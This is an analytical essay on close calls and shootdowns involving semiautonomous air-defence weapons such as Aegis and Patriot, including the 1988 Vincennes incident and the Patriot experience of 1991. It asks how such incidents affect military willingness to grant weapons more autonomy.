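# Close calls with semiautonomous weapons and military willingness to grant autonomy

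## Semiautonomous weapons, close calls and how willingness can be measured

A semiautonomous weapon engages only targets that a human has selected, although it may find, track and rank them itself. A supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while a human watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no human approving or supervising each engagement. Armed forces have used semiautonomous and supervised autonomous weapons for decades, mostly in air and missile defence, where attacks can be too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle by hand. The US Army has fielded Patriot, a ground-based missile system, since 1984. The US Navy has Aegis, the combat system that runs the radars and missiles of its cruisers and destroyers, and Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships at close range. At least 89 militaries operate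 air defences of some kind, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021).

Some semiautonomous weapons have fired on friendly or civilian aircraft, or come close to doing so. Do these incidents make military leaders less willing to give weapons more autonomy? The question is current in the United States, where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026. Two months later, an internal Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for the project (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

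Military leaders could plausibly respond to a close call with a semiautonomous weapon in three ways. They may become more cautious and reduce the weapon's autonomy after seeing it go after the wrong target. They may instead be reassured because nobody died and the safeguards seem to have worked. Or they may treat the error as an ordinary defect, fix the software or retrain the crew, and keep the same level of automation.

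Close calls and accidents with Patriot have been followed by both greater trust and tighter restrictions. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, describes how the Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War trusting Patriot's automatic mode more, despite reports that it had nearly fired on friendly aircraft. After Patriot shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, the Air Force took away its crews' right to fire on their own judgement, and the Army added similar cases to their training. Either episode alone could therefore give a misleading picture of how armed forces learn.

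### From detection to the decision to fire

An air defence system has four main parts: radars that search the sky and track objects, a command module that works out where an interception could take place, launchers, and the interceptors they hold (missiles or shells). The U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defence divides the work into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon to it, engage, and assess the result.

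Hawley traces the Gulf War close calls to the tracking and identifying step, which involves two separate judgements. Classification determines what an object is, such as a cruise missile or a particular model of fighter, and identification determines whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral. Either can fail without the other. A computer may mistake an aircraft for a missile, or a crew may correctly recognise an aircraft but mistake it for the enemy's.

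Crews prefer to identify an aircraft by physical evidence. One source is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that sends a signal to an aircraft and receives a coded reply if it is friendly. Without such evidence, crews rely on procedure and judge whether the aircraft's position, height, heading and timing fit the agreed rules for friendly traffic. A missing IFF reply is ambiguous, because it can come from an enemy or from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Army includes the lack of a proper code among the grounds on which a commander may declare an aircraft hostile. Ballistic missiles are easier to identify because their flight path is distinctive.

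Commanders also decide in advance how sure a crew must be before it fires. Under "weapons tight", the normal status in US doctrine, crews may fire only at targets that meet the criteria for hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly, and under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on direct orders. The same machine showing the same radar picture can therefore lead to a launch under one status but not under another.

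In semiautomatic mode the system fires only if the operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. The computer may have done much the same tracking, classifying and ranking in both modes. Patriot crews can still intervene in automatic mode by putting an "engage hold" on a single track, which blocks automatic fire at that track alone, or by aborting a missile in flight. Hawley nevertheless calls the mode mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence the computer's logic while it runs.

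Aegis offers finer control. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* describes four settings. In manual, people direct each engagement. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution. Auto SM automates more of the process but still requires a human action before launch, and Auto-Special fires at whatever meets its parameters unless someone intervenes. A captain can combine the settings, for instance by using Auto-Special against cruise missiles and Auto SM against aircraft. Only the captain may activate them, or delegate that power in writing to the officer on watch. No voltage reaches the weapons until someone turns a physical key. Scharre watched a crew run through the settings in a simulator. A manual shot took less than a minute, Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and in Auto-Special the missiles launched within seconds of the key being turned.

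Human approval may provide little real control at such a pace. Bode and Watts set out five levels of control, from most to least human involvement: a person deliberates about a specific target, chooses from the computer's list, approves the computer's choice, has a limited time to veto it, or is not involved at all. They argue that when a system runs at machine speed, approval becomes in practice a time-limited veto. Hawley goes further and regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in effect. The argument for keeping the approval step is that it limits the damage. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that a semiautonomous system stops and waits after each task, so a person can catch a fault before it repeats. Without that stop, a weapon could in the worst case keep engaging the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

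"Semiautonomous" and "supervised autonomous" often describe a mode of operation rather than a piece of equipment. Patriot is a semiautonomous weapon in semiautomatic mode and a supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode, and Aegis makes the same change when a captain activates Auto-Special. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, similarly classes both as human-supervised autonomous systems that can quickly revert to human control. A history of close calls limited to weapons with no automatic mode would exclude Patriot and Aegis, so the relevant incidents include both semiautonomous and supervised autonomous operation.

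The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapons, uses slightly different terms, counting supervised weapons as a subclass of autonomous ones. The terminology is still disputed. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complained in July 2026 that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Close calls and fatal errors

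A close call is an event in which a weapon fired, or was about to fire, on a target its users did not mean to hit, and nobody died. If someone died, the event is a fatal error. The Department of Defense uses the term unintended engagement for the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. This covers fatal errors and close calls in which the weapon fired, but not launches that someone stopped in time. When the target belongs to one's own side or an ally, the event is friendly fire, which military writers also call fratricide.

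A study of close calls should include fatal errors for comparison, because the same chain of mistakes may lead to either, depending only on whether the missile happens to hit. If leaders learn from what an incident reveals about the machine, a near miss and a shootdown with the same cause should change their willingness to grant autonomy about equally. If they act only after deaths, they are responding to the loss, and a long run of close calls could have no effect.

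Close calls are also less well documented than shootdowns. A shootdown leads to a board of inquiry, whereas Hawley knew of the Gulf War close calls only from anecdotal reports. Outsiders can study only the close calls that somebody thought worth writing down, and quite possibly those are the ones somebody acted on. As a result, close calls probably look more influential than they are.

Not every error counts against automation. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after misreading the situation themselves, and both Work and *Army of None* suggest that more automation might have helped. A commander could reasonably conclude from that case that more automation is needed.

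### Five measures of willingness

Willingness to grant autonomy is a state of mind, whether of one person or many, so outsiders can only infer it. They can observe five things: the modes commanders permit, who holds engagement authority, written policy, what the armed forces buy, and what officers say.

The mode a commander permits is the most direct evidence of willingness to grant autonomy, provided the situations being compared are similar. The Aegis captain whom Scharre interviewed was content to sail the Gulf for months with no automatic settings active, so long as he had them tested and ready. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Phalanx operators normally control the gun themselves and switch to automatic when more threats come in than a person can track. We can therefore infer little about a captain's general attitude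 from the use of automatic mode under missile attack, but a good deal if the ship stays in manual under the same attack.

Engagement authority is the right to order a weapon to fire, held at a stated level of command. In US practice it starts with the joint force commander, who can delegate it. Patriot crews usually need an order from above to fire at aircraft, whereas crews of Avenger, a short-range missile system, more often decide for themselves within standing rules. Engagement authority is hard to interpret as a measure of willingness to grant autonomy, because a headquarters that takes authority back may distrust the machine, the crew or both, and the order alone seldom shows which. The term "autonomous operations" can also mislead, since the Army's manual applies it to a unit that has lost contact with headquarters and whose human commander must decide alone.

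Written policy applies more broadly than any single order, but it leaves much to discretion, and purchasing decisions can be stricter than the rules require. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a small loitering weapon that the Pentagon developed after the Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers across an area of 62 square miles. Its tests succeeded, but Work reports that defense leaders declined to field it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, and a data link that would have let a human intervene would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

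Officers' statements are the easiest evidence to gather and the weakest. Horowitz observes that senior defense leaders sometimes refer to a requirement for a "human in the loop", although US policy contains no such requirement. An officer also gives up nothing by sounding cautious in a speech or a survey, while one who forbids automatic mode accepts a greater risk that a missile gets through. The five measures can easily diverge. For example, a service might withdraw engagement authority from its crews in the same year that it orders more highly automated interceptors. Calling that service "more cautious" without naming the measure would be almost meaningless.

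A fall in willingness is not necessarily an improvement, either. Psychologists distinguish automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, from the opposite error of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Calibrated trust avoids both errors by matching how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Scharre traces both people's confidence in autonomous systems and their fear of them to the fact that these systems do exactly what they are programmed to do, which works well in the conditions the designers foresaw but can fail badly outside them.

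Hawley blames the Army for trusting Patriot blindly, but also warns that operators who control the system too tightly during a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed. After a system misidentifies an aircraft, a commander who forbids automatic fire at aircraft but still allows it against ballistic missiles may have calibrated trust well. Forbidding all automatic fire may replace too much trust with too little.

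### Whether the incident caused the change

Armed forces change their rules constantly, so an incident may not have caused the change that followed it. Four tests help, and the simplest is whether the change came soon after the incident and was not already under way. Analysts also have to rule out other causes. Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that in June 2026 the president directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. If a service loosened its limits on automatic fire that summer, the directive would be enough to explain the change, regardless of its crews' experience with the weapons.

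The second test is whether the people who made the change named the incident as their reason, ideally in a document from the time. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because an institution may prefer to blame a crew when its equipment is at fault, or the equipment when its training is at fault. The third test is whether the restriction lasted. A restriction that disappears within weeks looks like alarm, whereas one that outlasts the commanders who imposed it suggests a settled change of mind. By this standard, the Air Force's limits on Patriot are strong evidence, since Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

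Comparison with forces that had no such incident is the most demanding test, but the available evidence is poorly suited to it. If those forces changed in the same way at the same time, the incident probably made little difference. But armed forces also differ in ways unrelated to their accidents. *Army of None* contrasts the Navy's wary handling of Aegis with the Army's faith in Patriot in 2003. The memory of the *Vincennes* could explain the Navy's tighter control, but so could differences in experience or practice. The captain whom Scharre interviewed had eighteen years' experience when he took command of his destroyer, while the officer who made the decision in the first Patriot shootdown was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. Aegis crews also use their system daily at sea, and Patriot crews get far less practice.

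Pentagon leaders rejected LOCAAS after successful tests because of errors it might make. So a force that is cautious after a close call may have been just as cautious before it, and there is no way to tell without evidence from the years before the incident.

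## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, but the ship's Aegis computers had correctly recorded an aircraft climbing steadily along a civilian air route. If deaths alone were enough to make military leaders restrict an automated weapon, this incident should have led them to do so.

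Most of the evidence comes from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. His team could compare the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. The tapes recorded the radar track and what most operators did at their consoles, but not what the captain and his two senior officers called up on theirs.

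### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The *Vincennes* and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* had opened fire on Iranian gunboats four minutes before the airliner took off, and the fight was still going on. One of the *Vincennes*'s guns then jammed, and the ship had to turn so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center, where the crew runs sensors and weapons. The crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate *Stark* the year before and killed 37 sailors, intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian operation around the Fourth of July, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft.

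Aegis gives each object on its radar a track number and a file with its position, speed, altitude and IFF codes. An operator who selects a track sees these figures on a small readout. The captain and his senior officers also had four large screens showing the overall picture, but in 1988 these could not display altitude. IFF Mode II is only for military aircraft, while all aircraft can use Mode III. The airliner sent a Mode III code from before takeoff until the missiles hit.

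| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track 47 nautical miles away, Mode III only | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, still Mode III only | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The ship tells its superiors that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
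| 06:52 | 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain holds fire and the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles | Reports of falling altitude reach the captain late in this minute |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles | The ship launches two missiles, which hit at 13,500 feet |

The F-14 label probably came from a real signal sent by a different aircraft. The identification supervisor was using a separate IFF display that picked up replies only from a set range, which did not follow the track he selected. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and stayed on that track for almost 90 seconds, so the display kept covering the area near the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, and Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. The signal's code matched one that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, but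 it never appeared in Aegis's own file on the airliner.

The altitude reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began wrongly calling out that it was descending, eventually shouting. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. He later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

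Some sailors identified the aircraft correctly. One man in the combat information center saw it climbing slowly and called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, operators concluded that it was a regular airliner, but their tactical action officer did not remember hearing them say so.

Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. His superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, had agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first, but Less had no live data link to check the identification. By Fogarty's estimate, Rogers had known of a possible threat for three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided. He turned the firing key himself, and a sailor then pressed the button that authorised launch. Since people both selected the target and fired, Aegis was operating as a semiautonomous weapon. The ship's one working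 Phalanx gun was in automatic mode but under a "hold fire" order.

The first official account repeated the crew's errors. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the public that the aircraft had been diving, had been outside its air corridor and had been flying at more than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted him on all three points.

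### Stress, software or an accident waiting to happen

Fogarty could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so he asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which people convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. Once the coordinator believed the plane was an F-14, he expected it to dive. His expectation had some basis, because of the 150 aircraft that US ships in the area had challenged in the previous month, 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial. The airliner's silence seemed to confirm the story, although its pilot was busy climbing out and probably not monitoring the distress frequency.

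This explains why so many mistakes pointed the same way, but some of the testimony behind the explanation is unreliable. Several operators remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. According to the tapes, the aircraft was at that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell. Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation for the reports of descent. The coordinator may have read out the range, which was decreasing, and he or his listeners may have mistaken it for the altitude. A confusing readout and a noisy room could cause that mistake without any psychological distortion.

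Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, places the cause much earlier, in how the Pentagon bought the software. He calls his account software development lifecycle theory. Contractors traditionally built military software by the "waterfall" method, which moves through requirements, design, coding, testing and deployment in strict order, and users have meaningful input only near the end. Ding argues that this makes accidents more likely because interfaces come out awkward, nobody learns how crews will really use the system, and known hazards stay in place when redesign has become too expensive.

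Ding's main source on Aegis is Matt Jaffe, who was a systems engineer in the 1970s at RCA, which built Aegis. Jaffe had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems and wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He remembers "screaming at my boss" about it. RCA left the indicator out, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads. Jaffe also recalls that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

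Jaffe was speaking long after the shootdown, but Ding also cites evidence gathered before it, which hindsight could not have influenced. Between September 1987 and March 1988, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office interviewed officials about Aegis testing. They found that test crews could often work out roughly when and from where a mock attack would come. A crew trained that way would have had little practice at telling an airliner from an attacker in crowded airspace.

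Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer, proposed a more specific software explanation in a 1992 thesis that looked for organisational causes instead of stress. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then switched it to 4131 to match the number the *Sides* was using. On Dotterway's account, a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away then received the number 4474, and crew members who asked about 4474 heard that it was descending.

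This idea is plausible but unproven, and the tapes support part of it. At 06:52 an operator selected track number 4474 for five seconds, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. That is close to the 445 knots that the *Vincennes* later reported for its supposed F-14, while the airliner was flying at about 380. But the distant aircraft was at 11,900 feet at the time, which hardly suggests a dive at the ship. Fogarty also found no mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships.

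Fogarty judged that Aegis had "functioned as designed". Ding blames the design itself, and points out that the investigators' 153-page report never mentions RCA. He has a good case that poor displays made the error easier to make, but a weaker one that the waterfall method was decisive. Other crews used the same software without shooting down an airliner, and the adviser could have seen the correct altitude by glancing at his console.

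Under an older theory, such an event should surprise no one. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term "normal accidents" for disasters that are inevitable, though not necessarily frequent, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresees, and tight coupling means that one failure quickly sets off the next. Perrow developed the idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

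The *Vincennes* fits the first condition well. Unusual weather, a badly placed IFF range, a jammed gun and a flight that left 27 minutes late combined within a few minutes. It fits the second less well, because the ship had seven minutes and its missiles could not launch until a person turned a key, whereas the failures behind Three Mile Island took thirteen seconds, according to *Army of None*. Much of the time pressure came from the crew's belief that they were under attack. The theory also gives a commander little to act on, because it predicts that some accident will happen but not which precautions would prevent it.

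Researchers who studied aircraft carriers, power grids and nuclear plants replied that some organisations, which they called high-reliability organisations, run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) lists five habits of these organisations. They study every failure and near miss, and treat a quiet period as a sign that they may be missing something. They resist simple explanations. They always keep a few people focused on what the system is actually doing. They rehearse how to handle surprises. They let anyone with relevant knowledge raise an alarm and stop the work.

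By that standard, the *Vincennes* crew failed when a man stood up and gave the right answer and nobody stopped to check it. Rogers had also unintentionally weakened a safeguard by moving his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer to coordinate the operators watching the aircraft. The coordinator who reported the descent thought the less experienced officer was weak and began to act as leader himself. These failures better explain why nobody corrected the error before launch than how it began.

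### What the Navy changed

Fogarty recommended changes to displays, training and procedure. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to look into making the IFF display follow the selected track. Crowe suggested that the screens might also show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending", similar to the indicator Jaffe had wanted in the 1970s.

Fogarty proposed training crews with a common guide to identifying aircraft in crowded skies and with live missile exercises in which some target drones would imitate airliners. He also wanted a study of how stress affects crews on ships like the *Vincennes*. He recommended that the captain of the *Vincennes* strengthen the coordinator's position and relieve the air-defence adviser of radio duties.

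Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the report, with some modifications, on 19 August 1988 and sent it to the Navy for action. A White House statement that day (Reagan Library, 1988) called the shootdown ultimately the result of the war between Iran and Iraq. Nobody was punished. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, had issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for passing on unchecked information, but Carlucci withdrew it on Crowe's advice.

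It is harder to establish how much of this the Navy carried out. Hawley, the Army psychologist, told Scharre that the Navy spent a lot of money on learning how to use Aegis without repeating the mistake. But *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that still taught a rule that could have led a crew to shoot down the airliner. The manual warned sailors that IFF equipment may malfunction and advised them to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

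There is no sign that the Navy restricted Aegis's automatic modes. None of Fogarty's published recommendations mentions them, and he advised against any change to the rules of engagement. The public version of his report leaves out the section on the ship's Aegis settings, so a classified restriction is possible, but other evidence suggests there wasn't one. Crowe strongly supported keeping an Aegis cruiser in the area because Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles could arrive within seconds of launch. The Navy also kept buying the system, and by 2018 more than eighty of its warships carried it. The captain kept his authority to fire. Navy leaders had little reason to restrict an automatic mode in response to an error people had made while operating the system manually.

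### Did Aegis crews become a high-reliability organisation?

Scharre argues in *Army of None* that Aegis crews learned from the *Vincennes*, the later Patriot shootdowns and long experience, and now operate a very complex weapon with few accidents. Dietterich makes the firmer claim that the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after the *Vincennes* shootdown, but he cites only Scharre's book.

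Scharre draws mostly on what he saw and heard at the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the centre, said that officers and senior sailors begin writing a ship's automatic firing rules months before it deploys. Once the ship arrives, they test the rules against local traffic with the weapons physically disabled. In a demonstration, the officer who controlled the firing key disabled the weapons again right after an automatic launch, and the crew showed that they could destroy a missile in flight. Hawley said that Navy leaders in charge of Aegis were "absolutely paranoid" about another *Vincennes*.

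These careful habits match several of the five on Dietterich's list, but Scharre does not show when they began. Some may predate 1988, and the head of a training centre is likely to show a visitor his service at its best. The absence of any similar incident in nearly thirty years, which Scharre also cites, is weaker evidence than it seems because Aegis ships seldom fired at aircraft in those decades and had few chances to repeat the error. A similar incident did occur in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea.

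The Navy has stronger evidence of improved safety from SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme it created after losing the *Thresher* in 1963. The programme set written standards for every critical part and required repeated inspections. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963 and, Scharre reports, has since lost none that the programme had certified. Aegis has no comparable before-and-after record, so although Scharre's claim that crews became more careful is credible, his evidence does not show that the shootdown made them so.

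### More automation, or less trust in the whole arrangement

Scharre argues that the incident favours automation. The crew had too much information to handle, whereas a computer would not have lost track of an altitude reading. He thinks an automatic system with well-written rules should not have fired at an aircraft that was on a civilian route and transmitting a civilian code. Fogarty lent this view some support, writing that Rogers might have held fire if he had relied on Aegis's data alone.

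Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output. But Aegis made no such identification. Crowe stressed that the system could not tell aircraft types apart and that this remained a matter for human judgement. Aegis held the aircraft's altitude, speed and code, which all pointed towards an airliner, but the key people misread these figures or never looked at them. The adviser who trusted his colleagues over the data comes closest to algorithm aversion. The identification supervisor made nearly the opposite mistake by taking a reading from his IFF display at face value.

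Whether more automation would have saved the airliner depends on how much the false report of a descent mattered, and the senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about that. Crist thought the report might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted it. He thought that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained an unidentified contact closing on the ship and ignoring warnings, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

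A better display or a well-designed automatic mode might have prevented the shootdown if Crist was right. If Crowe was right, correct data would not have been enough, and automation would have helped only if its rules were more cautious than Captain Rogers, who would have approved them. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre of its air corridor, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. He also knew that Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and routes. An automatic system with firing rules based on the same assumptions could have shot down the airliner even if nobody had misread its altitude.

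The case therefore supports distrust of the whole arrangement at least as well as it supports trust in the machine. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, argues generally that brittleness and opacity are "upstream design problems, not operator problems". On the *Vincennes* the problem went beyond software. Fogarty observed that naval weapons could reach further, and often react faster, than sensors could identify targets. He considered a visual check the only certain way to tell an airliner from an attacker, and the United States did not have enough aircraft in the region to make these checks around the clock.

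## Patriot before 2003: close calls followed by greater reliance

Unlike the *Vincennes* shootdown, the close calls reported with Patriot happened in automatic mode, and nobody died. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley writes that the Army at first told crews not to use that mode, then reversed itself and trusted it more after the 1991 Gulf War. Other documents support much of this account. They also show that the Army favoured automatic fire before the war, and that Patriot units stopped using it for a time during the war.

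### A mode borrowed from Safeguard

Hawley worked on development studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. He thought Patriot in semiautomatic mode was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the previous missile system. Automatic mode was so different that he asked an engineer at the prime contractor where its engagement rules had come from. The engineer said they had been adapted from Safeguard, the first operational US defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s.

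Safeguard was nearly autonomous, because its computer controlled the battle once people gave permission to begin. Hawley considers that reasonable for a system meant to defend against the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, a situation in which commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot had to work much lower, in crowded airspace where a computer could more easily mistake one object for another.

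The early studies therefore found automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Operators had to handle those cases, if they had the time and expertise. Some in the Army disagreed with the studies and wanted automatic mode to be preferred. By Hawley's account the cautious side won, and when Patriot was fielded, the guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. The Army kept the mode because it was already available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

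### What the Army preferred in 1987

In a 2011 letter to Armed Forces Journal, *Controlling armed robots*, Hawley wrote that this "official" position lasted until the Gulf War. But the U.S. Army's manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) already gave automatic as the preferred engagement mode "because of the anticipated intensity of future conflicts". The Army was thinking of mass air attack, since Patriot could not engage ballistic missiles until upgrades began in 1988. Written doctrine had thus turned in favour of automatic fire about three years after Patriot was fielded.

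According to the manual, the computer selected targets by keeping a score for each aircraft. An aircraft gained points for friendly behaviour, such as using a safe-passage corridor or giving a correct IFF reply, and lost points for hostile behaviour, such as jamming the radar. Every few seconds the computer converted the total into an identity, from friend through unknown to hostile. Crews could choose between three sets of points, for peacetime, rising tension and war, but could not change the values. A valid reply to Mode 4, the encrypted military form of IFF, overrode the score and made the aircraft a "true friend".

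The computer could fire only at targets whose identity classification the current weapons status allowed. It ranked the eligible targets and updated the list every second. Crews could set an "operator override time" of up to 30 seconds, the minimum time a target had to stay on the list before the computer fired. Just before launch, the computer sent the aircraft another IFF query, and a valid reply stopped the shot. The computer skipped this check if the IFF equipment was out of order.

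These were real safeguards, but some depended on the same evidence. A friendly aircraft that strayed from the corridor with a broken transponder would have earned few points and then failed the final check too. An operator would have had to notice the mistake, possibly within seconds. One of the two operators at each battery had the job of protecting friendly aircraft.

Hawley and the manual may both be right. The Army left the choice of mode to each unit's standing procedures, so units may have stayed in semiautomatic mode even though doctrine favoured automatic. If so, the Gulf War gave crews a reason to follow existing Army doctrine and did not overturn it.

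### Scuds and false targets

Iraq fired crude ballistic missiles called Scuds at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Hawley argues that intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps, in too little time, for a person to take part in each one. Patriot's semiautomatic mode did not give crews enough help against Scuds, so they switched to automatic.

*False Alarms and False Targets*, a later U.S. Department of Defense study, confirms that when the air war began on 17 January 1991, computers directed Patriot fire and soldiers had no part in the decision. Patriot units began reacting to false targets on 18 January, two days before the first real missile attack on the Kuwait theatre, because their radars were picking up stray signals from surveillance aircraft, jamming equipment on fighters, airport radars and communications systems. On 21 January, the Los Angeles Times article *Patriots Apparently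 Doing Flawlessly but Saudis Silent* reported a Saudi statement that a technical error had set off two Patriots in Riyadh.

Patriot units then changed their procedures so that operators decided when to fire. New software and makeshift shrouds on the backs of the radars eventually stopped the false signals. The false alarms probably prompted the change in procedures, which would make it a clear case of soldiers trusting a weapon less after errors that killed nobody. However, the errors involved nonexistent missiles, not friendly aircraft. The two dangers are related, since one of the Patriot shootdowns in 2003 also began with a false missile track.

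Evidence that Patriot nearly fired on friendly aircraft in 1991 is much weaker. Hawley had only anecdotal reports of classification and identification errors, and he gives no dates, places, units or aircraft. His 2011 letter and an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), both discuss how the Army came to trust automatic mode but do not mention these errors. The close calls are plausible because tests found that Patriot made this kind of error. But no public record from the time appears to confirm them, and Hawley does not identify any leader who knew of them.

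### Success, real or apparent

Hawley writes that the Army left the war "very full of itself" about Patriot. The system's apparent success against Scuds had impressed the Army, but that success was doubtful. The Army later scaled back its claims, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. After a ten-month investigation, a House subcommittee concluded in 1992 that there was little evidence Patriot had hit more than a few Scuds. The General Accounting Office found the strongest kind of evidence for a destroyed warhead in only 9 percent of engagements. The other engagements did not necessarily fail, but this evidence was a weak basis for trusting Patriot more.

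The war's worst Patriot failure also gave leaders little reason to worry about firing too readily. Near the end of the war, a battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* recounts that the computer's timing had drifted because it had run for a long time without a restart, so it tracked incoming missiles less precisely. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for that long. Anyone who judged Patriot by its casualties would have worried about the missile that got through, and could have taken the aircraft that escaped as proof that the safeguards worked.

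Hawley drew a different lesson. While working on automation in command and control for the air defence community at Fort Bliss, Texas, in 1992, he concluded that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He urged caution on the people who developed the system and its training, but "got nowhere". His paper *The Human Side of Automation* summarised research on how people work with automated machines and applied it to air defence. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

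Hawley is the only source for this endorsement, and the 1992 version of the paper was never published. He and two colleagues published a report under the same title in 2005, after the 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns. His 1992 argument also rested on general research and his experience of air defence systems, so the developers who dismissed it were rejecting a psychologist's forecast, not reports of specific near shootdowns.

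### Less training and an unrepaired fault

Hawley reports that after the war the Army staffed Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and gave them less training, which he sees as part of the same complacency. Budget pressure could also have caused this, because the whole Army was shrinking after the Cold War. His 2007 report describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed drills until they performed them well, which made them feel ready for combat but did not teach them to recognise when the computer was wrong.

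Meanwhile, operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers tried technical fixes, including more artificial intelligence, but their software upgrades did not fully solve the problem. The Army also did not add the problem to crew training or procedures. It assumed that operators would make up for the computer's errors, but never tested whether they could. When tests exposed human mistakes, officials usually called them isolated training problems to fix later, and mostly never fixed them. Similar errors were still common around 2006, in a test of software meant to correct the faults behind the 2003 shootdowns.

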